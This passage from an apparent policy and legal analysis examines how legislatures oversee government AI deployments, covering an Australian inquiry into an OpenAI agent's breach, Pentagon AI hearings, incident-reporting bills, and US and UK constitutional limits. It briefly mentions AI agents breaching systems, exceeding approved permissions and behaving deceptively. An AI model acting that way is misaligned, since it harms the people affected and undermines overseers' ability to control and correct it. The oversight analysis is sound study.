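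OpenAI had changed its practice by then. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training, and that the week before the hearing it had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

The law is also changing, though little of this is due to the committee. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review, which it had begun before the hearing. They include a requirement to report AI incidents by a deadline and a new safety regulator, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* describes the main provisions). The inquiry did get a written answer from the federal police, who had opened no investigation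 because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The documents revealed more about the government's own mistakes than the hearing did. Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked for them, and the minister released almost 100 pages. They show two things that Kwon could not have told the committee: OpenAI's email went unread for nearly 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days.

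A government's own deployment would be harder to investigate than a company's. In Australia, ministers were the injured party, so they had good reason to let the committee question OpenAI. If a department had deployed the agent, those ministers would have had to decide which of their own emails to release. Party loyalty also matters less when legislators are investigating a company. In August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on a different incident, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026).

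### Hearings on the Pentagon's own AI

On 29 April, 60 days after the first strikes of the Iran war, Hegseth appeared before Congress for the first time since the war began. The House Armed Services Committee had called the hearing to discuss the defence budget. Over almost six hours, Democrats raised the bombing of the school, the cost of the war and the use of scarce munitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical Democrats confront Hegseth about Iran war for the first time* (2026). Hegseth attacked his critics' "reckless, feckless and defeatist words". Military Times' *Don’t call it a ‘quagmire’* (2026) also reports that he deflected questions about the war's future.

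In the Senate Armed Services Committee the next day, some Democrats were worried that the military was ignoring important safeguards in its hurry to adopt AI. Hegseth said that the United States had to stay ahead and that AI helped with "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it" (Lee, 2026). His answer explains why the Pentagon wants AI in targeting, but not what any system did in a particular strike or who checked its work.

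Two weeks later, a House subcommittee questioned three officials who run the Pentagon's technology programmes: Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering; Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer; and Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit. DVIDS's *DOW Leaders Testify to House on Tech, Innovation* (2026) has a 74-minute recording. The senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, said the hearing was the witnesses' first in public before the committee, according to Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*.

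This hearing was a routine inspection, mainly of progress. The chairman wanted to hear how a reorganisation was going after four months. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) set out to explain how his office was equipping the department's most demanding users. A hearing like this can reveal delays and waste, but it is less likely to reveal that a model gave bad advice in March unless a member already knows enough to ask about it.

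The subcommittee's draft of section 1501, which would create a reporting programme for AI incidents, is dated 19 May, five days after the hearing. Nothing shows that the testimony influenced the draft, and staff had very likely started working on it before the hearing.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot take legislative action, held its own hearing on military AI. Critics warned that with AI, targeting could move faster than people could verify the targets. In November, eight months after the strike on the school, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still suggesting what members should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

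These hearings put officials on record as favouring AI and gave critics a platform. They do not seem to have settled the narrow factual questions in the March letter, which a committee would need answered before deciding whether a system should stay in use. Members could do better by holding a hearing on a single system after the department hands over the records, which the new majorities will be able to subpoena.

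### The effect of investigations on presidents

Hearings can have an effect even when witnesses evade questions. Using many decades of data, the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared presidents' approval ratings with the number of days that congressional committees spent investigating the executive, allowing for other influences such as the economy. Approval tended to fall when committees investigated more. Survey experiments, in which the researchers controlled what people read, gave similar results. Kriner and Schickler argue that presidents sometimes change policy to stop this loss of approval, or act more cautiously to avoid it.

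A scandal could both lower a president's approval and cause an investigation, but the experiments make it more plausible that the investigation itself has some effect on approval.

The finding may not apply well to an AI deployment. An investigation can hurt a president only if voters hear about it, and many would pay little attention to a dispute about a model's permissions on a power network. Voters would not see classified hearings at all. The political damage would probably be high after a blackout or a killing, and close to zero if a system had only been left on too long.

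### Records that make an investigation possible

Investigators depend on records that someone decided to keep before anything went wrong. For a model that acts on a network, they would need:

- the written approval, including the model's version and what it could do without asking a person
- every command the model issued, with the information it had at the time
- the names of people who approved or overrode commands
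- a preserved copy of the model and its settings, so that testers can try to reproduce a decision
- any later decision to extend the deployment

Before a high-consequence application goes into use, Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would require logging and record retention good enough to support oversight and investigation. It sets no period for keeping the records. For weapons, Schiff's Senate bill, S. 4697, would require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, but its exemption for cyberspace capabilities also covers this rule. Neither bill expressly requires the department to keep a copy of a model it replaces.

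Both bills and the House draft would also create reports on AI systems in use.

| | S. 4656, section 5 | House draft, section 1501 | S. 4697, section 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Theft, tampering, serious flaws and worrying behaviour involving AI models | Unintended harm, breaches of approved limits, serious loss of performance and near misses | Significant operational uses of AI, including successful ones |
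| First report to the department | Within 72 hours or 7 days, from the contractor | "Prompt", with no number of days | None specified |
| Report to Congress | Within 7 days after the department learns of the incident | Once a year from 2027 to 2031 | Every six months |
| Contents | An account of each incident | Totals, trends and corrective action | After-action reports, with details of civilian casualties |
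| Recipients | Armed services committees | Congressional defense committees | Armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees |

The notice in section 5 of S. 4656 is the fastest. A contractor has 72 hours to report that someone has stolen or tampered with a model, and seven days to report deceptive behaviour or unauthorised action by the model. The secretary then has seven days to notify the committees, so they should hear within 10 days of discovery in the first case and 14 in the second. If a rule like this had applied in the Medicare case, legislators would have known by 26 August, 15 days before OpenAI sent its email, but the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

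But section 5 is mainly about models that someone has attacked or that behave in unexpected ways. Suppose a model has permission to disconnect customers and cuts off a hospital because a map is out of date. Nobody has tampered with the model, and it has not exceeded its permissions. The contractor could reasonably conclude it has nothing to report.

Section 1501 would cover the hospital, because it counts any unintended operational, safety or security harm. It would also cover events that could have caused significant harm but didn't. Military personnel, civilian staff and contractors could report incidents in good faith without retaliation, which would give Congress's oversight some of the complaints it otherwise lacks. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that the fix was in place before continuing to use the system.

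The Senate bill's seven-day notice rule applies only to incidents that the department itself classes as needing a department-wide response. An official who wants to keep a system running has a reason to class its failures as local. Congress would have trouble noticing, because it would receive only totals and summaries, up to a year later. The better rule would combine the seven-day notice with the House draft's broad definition of an incident.

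One advantage of S. 4697 is that it would require the department to report on important uses that went well. Without those reports, committees would hear mostly about failures and could not tell whether five incidents came from ten uses or ten thousand. Every six months, the secretary would also have to list each fielded system that does not comply with the law, along with any legal justification for keeping it in use.

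### Whether a deployment can be undone

Someone who wants officials to move quickly could argue that hearings are enough for most AI deployments. If a model performs badly, a committee can expose the problem and the department can switch the model off, with only a few weeks of imperfect service. Requiring a vote beforehand would delay every deployment, including the many that turn out well. On this view, legislators should save their effort for the systems that cause trouble.

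The Medicare case fits this argument fairly well. Albanese called the breach minor, the agency could repair the portal, and the late hearing did little harm. A vote before deployment would probably add little for a drafting assistant or a program that sorts invoices.

The argument fails for irreversible harms. An inquiry into the strike on the school can establish what part, if any, AI played, but it can't help the children who died there. Similarly, switching off a model doesn't retrieve secret information it has already sent to the wrong recipient.

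A less obvious problem is that a department can come to depend on a model before legislators hold a hearing on it. After a year of use, the department may have reassigned the staff who used to do the work, let their skills lapse and designed new procedures around the model. It can then truthfully tell a committee that switching the model off would be dangerous. A deployment that was reversible when officials approved it may no longer be reversible by the time of the hearing. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each step saves money or time and looks sensible on its own.

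Legislators can reasonably rely on hearings after deployment only if the department can still stop using the model. S. 4656 would require fallback procedures and measures to continue the mission if a system fails. But written procedures go out of date, so a committee should ask when staff last worked without the model and for how long. If a mistake could kill people immediately, a later hearing can't replace a check before deployment.

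### The system left on after day 10

In the power grid case, the attack ends on day 10 and the department leaves the model running. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, so there may be no complaint to start an investigation. A complaint is most likely to come from the utilities' engineers, who work for private companies, can see what the model does to their networks, and may dislike sharing control with it.

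The situation might count as an incident under Section 1501, depending on how officials wrote the approval at hour 36. If they allowed the model to act "until the attack ends", it would be operating outside its approved limits from day 10, and staff would have to report the breach. If they set no end date, there would be no breach to report. Section 5 of S. 4656 probably would not apply either way, and the after-action report under S. 4697 could be months away.

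The timing of a hearing depends mostly on when the committee finds out about the deployment. If the department gave notice at hour 84 and members moved as fast as the Australian committee did after OpenAI's email, they would hold a hearing around day 30, ten days before the developer replaces the model. If they waited as long as Congress waited for Hegseth after the Iran war began, counting from hour 36, the hearing would fall around day 62. By then the old model would have been gone for three weeks, and its logs might be gone too. The committee should therefore write to the department as soon as it receives the notice and ask it to preserve the model and its logs.

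At the hearing, members should question the utilities' engineers as well as the department's officials. They could ask:

- Who decided on day 10 to keep the model running, and for what purpose?
- What has it changed on the networks since then?
- Which of its tasks can people no longer do without it?

The department could test the answers to the last question in a planned exercise. At a quiet hour, it would take the model off one network and have the engineers run that network themselves. If they managed easily, the department would have little reason to refuse a shutdown date, and Congress could back that date by banning further spending on the model. If they struggled, an immediate cutoff might cause the blackout the model was meant to prevent. Congress would then have to fund a gradual withdrawal that left enough time to retrain the engineers before the money for the model ran out.

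## Constitutional limits on notice, consultation and approval

The US Constitution does not allow a committee or a single chamber of Congress to cancel a deployment by its own vote. The other ways of involving Congress are lawful in some form. Presidents mostly follow them in ordinary business but claim a right to delay or ignore them when secrecy or military command is at stake, and courts have seldom had to rule on that claim.

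### The Chadha case

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, using a power that Congress had delegated to the attorney general, because Chadha was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. But the statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. On 16 December 1975, three days before the deadline, the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without the involvement of the Senate or the president. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and held no debate or recorded vote.

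In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the House's legislative veto had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Chadha would have to leave the country, and the attorney general would have to deport him. Congress can make such changes only by passing a law, so both chambers must agree to the same measure and present it to the president to sign or veto. Burger was willing to concede that the legislative veto was useful, but he held that this did not make it constitutional.

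He explained in a footnote why waiting periods are different. Under a 1934 statute, new rules for federal courts took effect only after the attorney general had reported them to Congress and a session had ended. Congress could not cancel the rules by a simple vote, but it had time to pass a law against them. In 1973 it passed such a law to delay new rules of evidence, which it later revised.

In *Chadha*, the court struck down the House's veto but kept the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. If Congress let the Pentagon use some class of AI system subject to a committee's veto, a court could likewise strike down the veto but leave the permission in place. Congress can guard against this by adding a clause that ends the permission if a court strikes down the veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) suggests.

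### Committee vetoes and other shortcuts

Suppose a statute let the department put a frontier model on the power grid unless the House Armed Services Committee voted against it. A court would not enforce that vote, because it would change officials' legal powers without the full House, the Senate or the president taking part.

Courts have also rejected attempts to get around the rule. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling against a veto that required both chambers, because the president still had no part. In 1991 it rejected a veto by nine members of Congress who sat, supposedly as individuals, on a review board for Washington's airports. Congress then limited the board to making recommendations, but required the airports to delay their plans while the board and Congress considered them. In *Hechinger*, a federal appeals court struck down this arrangement too, largely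 because the board could choose whether to cause the delay.

*Hechinger* is a problem for some otherwise attractive proposals for overseeing AI. A dozen members consulted by telephone can advise against a deployment, but Congress probably could not give them the power to pause it. Nor could it give a senator a vote on the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. O'Keefe's expert office could test a system and write a damning report, but it could not order the system shut off. Under the procedure adapted from Germany, an objection by 22 House members to a new version of a model could not by itself make the department wait. Congress could get nearly the same result by imposing the same fixed wait on every new version and using the 22 objections only to force a vote inside the House.

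Courts have been more willing to accept a pause started by someone outside Congress. When a losing bidder protests a government contract, work on the contract normally stops while the Government Accountability Office reviews the protest. Two appeals courts upheld this arrangement, partly because the agency can go ahead for compelling reasons and need not follow the office's advice. A similar rule might let a power company start a short review if it objected to a model on its network. The Supreme Court has never considered such a pause, so Congress would be taking a risk.

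Congress also can't use the Senate's power to confirm officials to approve AI deployments, although the title of O'Keefe's article might suggest that it can. In a passage that Open Casebook reprints, Burger found only four constitutional provisions that let one chamber act alone with legal force: the House's power to impeach, and the Senate's powers to try impeachments and to approve appointments and treaties. The appointments provision doesn't cover an AI system, because the system isn't appointed to an office even if it runs much of a department.

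Congress still enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the *Chadha* ruling and the end of 2013, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Agencies may obey these vetoes because the committees that hold them also help decide next year's budget. An unenforceable committee veto over AI could therefore have some effect in normal times, much as informal holds do for arms sales. It would be least reliable in an emergency, when the secretary has the best excuse for ignoring it.

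### Waiting periods, approvals and expiry dates

The 15-day wait in S. 4656 is constitutionally secure because the period is fixed and no part of Congress can lengthen it. One existing statute instead gives Congress 30 days but extends the period if both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, to allow the president time to consider a veto and Congress time to override it. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of such extensions unsettled. An AI law could avoid the question by setting a longer fixed period from the start.

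Congress can also decide how much the executive may do during the wait. It might let a model monitor the grid for the 15 days without changing any settings. It could also create a fast procedure for passing an early approval, so that an unopposed deployment would not have to wait the full period. Neither conflicts with *Chadha*, because the original statute would set the interim limits and the early approval would itself be a law.

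O'Keefe's scheme complies because it uses ordinary legislation throughout. Congress passes the ban and later each exception, and the president either signs each bill or has his veto overridden. Passing the ban is the hard part because a president who wants to avoid the restriction will presumably veto it. Its supporters would then need two-thirds of both chambers, or would have to attach the ban to a bill he needs. Once the ban is law, a majority in either chamber can keep it in force by refusing to pass exceptions.

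Some lawyers think this kind of refusal amounts to a one-house veto. They have mostly argued about the REINS Act, a bill that would stop major regulations from taking effect until Congress approved them. Opponents object that either chamber could block a regulation by doing nothing. Supporters reply that the bill would let agencies only propose such regulations, not issue them, and that Congress may always decline a proposal. No court has ruled because the bill has never passed. The answer seems to depend on whether the executive already holds the power. O'Keefe's ban is on the safer side, at least for civilian agencies, because it removes the power before anyone asks for an exception.

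For the same reason, Congress should provide for a confirmation vote by setting an expiry date. The statute would allow an emergency deployment for, say, 21 days, and only a new law could extend it. A chamber that refused would be declining to pass a law. A statute that gave open-ended permission but withdrew it if either chamber voted no would have much the same practical effect, but it would probably be void. Congress could not copy the German and Canadian votes exactly, because neither goes to a president for signature.

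The War Powers Resolution shows how much Congress lost in *Chadha*. In its 1973 form, the resolution let both chambers order troops home without the president's signature, so, as Just Security points out, Congress didn't need veto-proof majorities. Most lawyers now assume that such an order would have no legal force. Opponents of a military operation therefore need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and they often can't get half. In June 2025, for example, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution requiring approval for further action against Iran (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*).

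### Signing statements and the 2026 defence act

A president who dislikes part of a bill can sign it and publish his objections in a signing statement. Trump did this with the 2026 defence act, which contains the duty to notify Congress when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon. His *Statement by the President* (White House, 2025) lists five sections that require a notice, certificate or report to Congress before certain military or diplomatic actions. He wrote that these sections cover only actions for which advance notice is "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers.

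If Trump read S. 4656 the same way, he would have a second emergency exception. It would be wider than the one in the bill because the word "feasible" sets no deadline, while the bill's exception has a 48-hour deadline.

Trump also claimed a power to withhold information under 25 sections, for instance when disclosure could impair national security or the executive's internal deliberations. He objected separately to section 1622, which requires information about sensitive programmes that fail or become compromised, and to section 6504, which requires the government to grant certain people security clearances. The first objection matters for AI because an incident report is information about a failure. The second matters because technical advisers are of little use in a secret consultation if the president can refuse to clear them.

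The statement does not mention Section 1061, the waiver notice. That is only modestly reassuring, because Trump introduced his lists with "including", so they are not complete. His objection to advance notice plainly doesn't apply to a duty that arises up to 30 days after the event, but his claim that he can withhold information might.

A signing statement can't amend a law, and courts need not follow it. But officials do follow it, and it has few downsides for the president. The House had passed the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Congress might well have overridden one. Signing with objections let Trump keep the parts he wanted without risking an override.

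### Control of secrets

The executive relies heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to justify withholding secrets. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not second-guess the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority over access to national security information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

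But Egan was a labourer appealing against his dismissal, and the case did not involve a congressional request for information. Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene in this field "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A statute ordering the secretary to describe AI deployments to named committees would clearly meet that exception. *Egan* therefore supports the president's control of secrets when Congress has not legislated, but it doesn't settle what happens when Congress has.

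### The 1986 opinion on late notice

For months, President Reagan did not tell Congress about secret arms shipments to Iran. The law on covert action required him to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" if he had not given prior notice. Charles Cooper, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defended the delay in *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986).

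Cooper argued that the clause giving the president the executive power covers all conduct of foreign affairs that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere, with secret diplomacy and intelligence operations at its core. In his view, a statute that intruded on this power would be void, so lawyers should read any ambiguous statute to leave the president as much discretion as the words allow. Because "timely" is ambiguous, he concluded that the president could wait until disclosure no longer threatened the operation, and that the statute gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to disclose it.

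On this view, any fixed deadline is objectionable because some operations outlast it. If the Central Intelligence Agency used a frontier model in a secret operation abroad for six months, a president who followed Cooper could withhold notice for six months, whatever the statute required.

Cooper admitted in a footnote that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not analysed all the arguments on both sides. He relied on *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court praised the president's independent power over foreign affairs, but Congress had authorised what the president did there. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the court refused to read *Curtiss-Wright* as giving the president unbounded power over foreign affairs, although it upheld the president's sole power to recognise foreign governments. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified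 documents, treats Cooper's opinion as part of a pattern of overreach by the office.

Later officials took a slightly narrower view. William Barr, who led the office in 1989, drafted a letter on the question, which Rostow (1989) summarised for the national security adviser in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*. Under Barr's reading, as summarised there, the president could withhold notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, until those circumstances ended. That October, President George H. W. Bush wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman that he expected to give any late notice within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer (White House, 1989).

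Cooper's argument is weakest for deployments inside the United States. He acknowledged that presidents have met constitutional obstacles when they pursued foreign policy through domestic action. Using a model to act on American power companies' networks is domestic action, even if the attacker is foreign.

Executive lawyers still decide most such questions because, as Just Security explains, the rest of the executive treats the Office of Legal Counsel's advice as binding. Members of Congress may see that advice late or never. The office's opinion on the Venezuela operation is dated 23 December 2025, eleven days before the raid, but Executive Functions reports that it was published, with redactions, only after the raid. In a letter of 7 June 2026, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked Trump to release the opinion behind his legal claims about the war in Iran. The formal notice they had received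 on 1 May contained the legal argument they were disputing. A duty to notify Congress of an AI deployment should therefore also require the executive to share its legal analysis.

### Congress's powers over money and the armed forces

The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, maintain a navy, make rules for the armed forces and declare war. Officials may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and an appropriation for the army can last no more than two years. Congress can use these powers to ban a type of weapon or refuse to pay for it. In 1973 it ended the bombing of Cambodia by prohibiting spending on it from 15 August.

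Executive branch lawyers accept that Congress may refuse to fund an activity, but they object to some conditions on funding. Cooper argued that Congress cannot make the president give up constitutional discretion in return for money, just as a state cannot make a citizen give up free speech in return for a public job. The Office of Legal Counsel (July 1989) applied this argument to a proposal to bar the use of an intelligence reserve fund for covert actions unless the president had first notified the committees. It concluded that the condition would be unconstitutional.

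Under Cooper's view, Congress could refuse to fund a secret AI system but could not fund it on the condition that the committees be told. The objection is that a power to refuse all funding should include the lesser power to require notice. Cooper would answer that Congress could then control any presidential decision by attaching conditions to its funding. Courts have not settled which argument prevails for covert action, and Congress has continued to attach conditions.

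### The steel seizure and Jackson's categories

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. He reported this to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. His reports did not change the result, because notifying Congress of an action does not authorize it.

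Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress wants:

- **With Congress:** the president has express or implied permission, and his power is greatest.
- **Congress silent:** there is neither permission nor prohibition, and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
- **Against Congress:** the president defies a statute and can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

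Most AI deployments today probably count as "with Congress". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy and use software under broad statutes and annual budgets. Civilian agencies have no constitutional powers of their own, so they need a statute for nearly everything they do. If Congress required notice, consultation or a vote, an official who complied would usually still be acting "with Congress". The table shows the position of an official who did not comply.

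| Procedure | Category after a breach | Military use | Intelligence use | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after deployment | Against Congress for the missing notice, though the deployment may still be lawful | Weak excuse once the operation is over | Best claim to delay, if the operation is abroad | Almost no excuse |
| Waiting period | Against Congress | Fair claim during an attack | Disputed abroad, weak at home | Very weak claim |
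| Consultation | Against Congress if the duty is firm, but arguable if the law leaves the president to judge when it is possible | Fair claim if there is truly no time | Secrecy claim, weaker if the group is small | Very weak claim |
| Prior approval | Against Congress | Fair claim during an attack, otherwise disputed | Disputed abroad, weak at home | Very weak claim |
| Confirmation vote | With Congress until the deadline, against it afterwards | Weaker as the attack recedes | Disputed abroad, weak at home | Very weak claim |
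| Hearings | No change to the deployment, since the dispute is about evidence | May protect operational secrets | Best claim to secrecy | Mostly limited to internal advice |

The claim about attacks rests on a widely accepted view that the president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. In the power grid case, he could argue at hour 36 that a 15-day wait would stop him from doing so. The argument is decent, though he would have to show that he needed the model, not just that it was convenient. It no longer applies by day 10, because there is no attack left to repel.

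It also matters whether the power companies consent. If they do, the department takes nobody's property. If one refuses and the department connects the model anyway, the case begins to resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Congress addressed part of this problem in 2015 with section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary of energy order emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency. The president must promptly notify the energy committees, and an order lapses after 15 days unless he renews the declaration. It is unclear whether the secretary could use such an order to put the Pentagon's model on a private network, but he would have a much stronger legal case than Truman had.

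### Suing over a missing notice

Members of Congress can rarely sue to enforce a requirement for notice or a vote. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members sued to overturn a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they had suffered no personal injury, only a loss of political power that they shared with all their colleagues. A year later the court struck down the same law in a case brought by New York City and others who stood to lose money.

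War powers cases have gone the same way. In April 1999, a group led by Representative Tom Campbell sued because Congress had not authorised the bombing of Yugoslavia, but an appeals court held that they lacked standing. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* concludes that courts have never set limits on a president's use of force. Secretary of State Marco Rubio can therefore call the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional with little risk that a court will rule against the administration. According to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*, he said in May 2026 that the administration complies with the resolution's notice rules "because we want to preserve good relations with Congress".

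A recent case about a missing notice is discouraging even for people with a real injury. In January 2025 Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general immediately, although a statute required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Several of the inspectors sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes agreed that Trump had broken the law. The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee had asked him for both the notice and the reasons, but they had received no response by the time of the ruling, CBS News reports.

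She still refused to reinstate them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains that the president could have sent the notice and lawfully dismissed them again 30 days later. According to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), losing 30 days of work was not an irreparable harm. Government Executive (2025) quotes her calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

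A judge could easily reason the same way about AI. If the department skipped a 15-day notice, it could send one late and carry on, and a power company that sued would struggle to show that the missing notice had harmed it. Congress could improve the company's chances by making the permission to deploy depend on the notice. The company could then complain of an unauthorised system on its network, a much more concrete injury. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because the permission would lapse through the department's failure to give notice rather than through a vote in Congress. Executive lawyers would probably object if the deployment was part of a military or secret operation.

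Congress can also pass a law allowing one of its chambers or committees to sue, but the chamber or committee would still have to show a concrete injury. Some judges have been more receptive to suits by members who have a legal right to particular information. In 2020 an appeals court let a group of House members sue under an old statute that entitles any seven members of the oversight committee to request documents. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but the members dropped the case in 2023 and the justices vacated the ruling. A notice law for AI might create a similar right, but it would be similarly uncertain whether members could sue to enforce it.

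### Demanding documents

When Congress demands information that the executive wants to keep, courts usually push both sides to bargain. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for FBI letters requesting its help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court in Washington declined to rule for either side and told the subcommittee and the department to negotiate. When the talks stalled, the court worked out a compromise in 1977 that let congressional staff check a sample of the unedited papers.

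*United States v. AT&T* may be the closest precedent for a dispute about a frontier model, because the supplier may hold test results and logs that a committee wants. A supplier willing to hand them over could be sued, as AT&T was. The committee would probably receive part of the material a year or so later.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House subpoenas to Trump's accountants and banks for his personal financial records. The Supreme Court rejected both sides' preferred rules. It told lower courts to consider whether Congress needed the president's papers or could use other sources, whether the subpoena was no broader than necessary, how well Congress had explained its legislative purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The House Oversight Committee settled for some of the records in 2022, more than three years after its subpoena.

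The approval for an AI deployment is an official paper, so the *Mazars* test may not apply directly, but a committee would be wise to draft its requests as if it did. Asking for the model's version, permissions and shutdown date serves an obvious legislative purpose, whereas the department could spend months disputing a request for every email about the attack.

### Questions no court has decided about AI

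No court has ruled on whether the government must notify Congress, consult it or get its approval before using an AI system. The Anthropic cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier. *Chadha* will apply to AI as it does to everything else, so it is settled that a committee veto is invalid. It is nearly as clear that an ordinary waiting period is lawful. The difficult questions are about requirements that affect military command.

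The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces but puts the president in command of them. A statute that forbade any military model to cut off a hospital's electricity without a person's approval looks like a rule, since Congress would set it in advance and it would apply to every operation. A statute that allowed one named model to defend one network for 21 days looks more like an order in a particular battle. O'Keefe wants Congress to examine individual systems because general rules miss too much, but the president would have a stronger constitutional objection to statutes that specific when they govern military use. His scheme is constitutionally safer for criminal investigations and prosecutions, the uses he worries about most.

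Courts also haven't considered how much deference an automated decision deserves. In *Egan*, the justices deferred to trained officials who had judged whether a person could be trusted. If a model chose a response in half a second, no official would have judged that response, and the approval at hour 36 might be the only human decision to defer to. A judge might then examine more closely how the official had tested the model. Requiring human approval could also help the president by keeping decisions with people he commands.

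### Britain

Parliament can pass any law, so a British court could not strike down an act that gave one House a veto. Either House can already annul many ministerial regulations by its own vote. If Parliament passed an act that let the Commons switch off an AI system by a simple resolution, the resolution would bind the government.

Until Parliament passes such an act, ministers can still direct the armed forces and foreign policy under the royal prerogative, the powers that remain with the Crown without any statute. In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London as the headquarters of the Royal Flying Corps, and argued that the prerogative let it do so without a legal duty to pay compensation. The House of Lords disagreed in 1920, because an act of 1842 already covered the taking of land for defence and required compensation. Where a statute already regulates what the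 government wants to do, the government can't use the prerogative to avoid the statute's conditions.

In *Miller* (2017), the Supreme Court held by eight to three that ministers could not use the prerogative to start Britain's departure from the European Union, because leaving would change domestic law and remove people's rights. Ministers needed an act of Parliament, not just a vote in the Commons. Parliament passed the act about seven weeks later. The judges also confirmed that courts don't enforce political conventions, so nobody could sue a prime minister for ignoring the convention on debates before military action.

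*Miller* would provide little basis for requiring parliamentary approval in the power grid case, because running a model with the utilities' consent would not change domestic law. If Parliament had passed a statute requiring notice or a vote for such deployments, *De Keyser* would prevent the government from using the prerogative to bypass it.

Parliament would need the government's cooperation to pass that statute. By custom, it does not pass a bill affecting the prerogative without the monarch's consent, which the monarch gives or refuses on ministers' advice. In 1999 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell introduced a bill to require Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq. The government advised the Queen to refuse consent, and the Commons never debated it.
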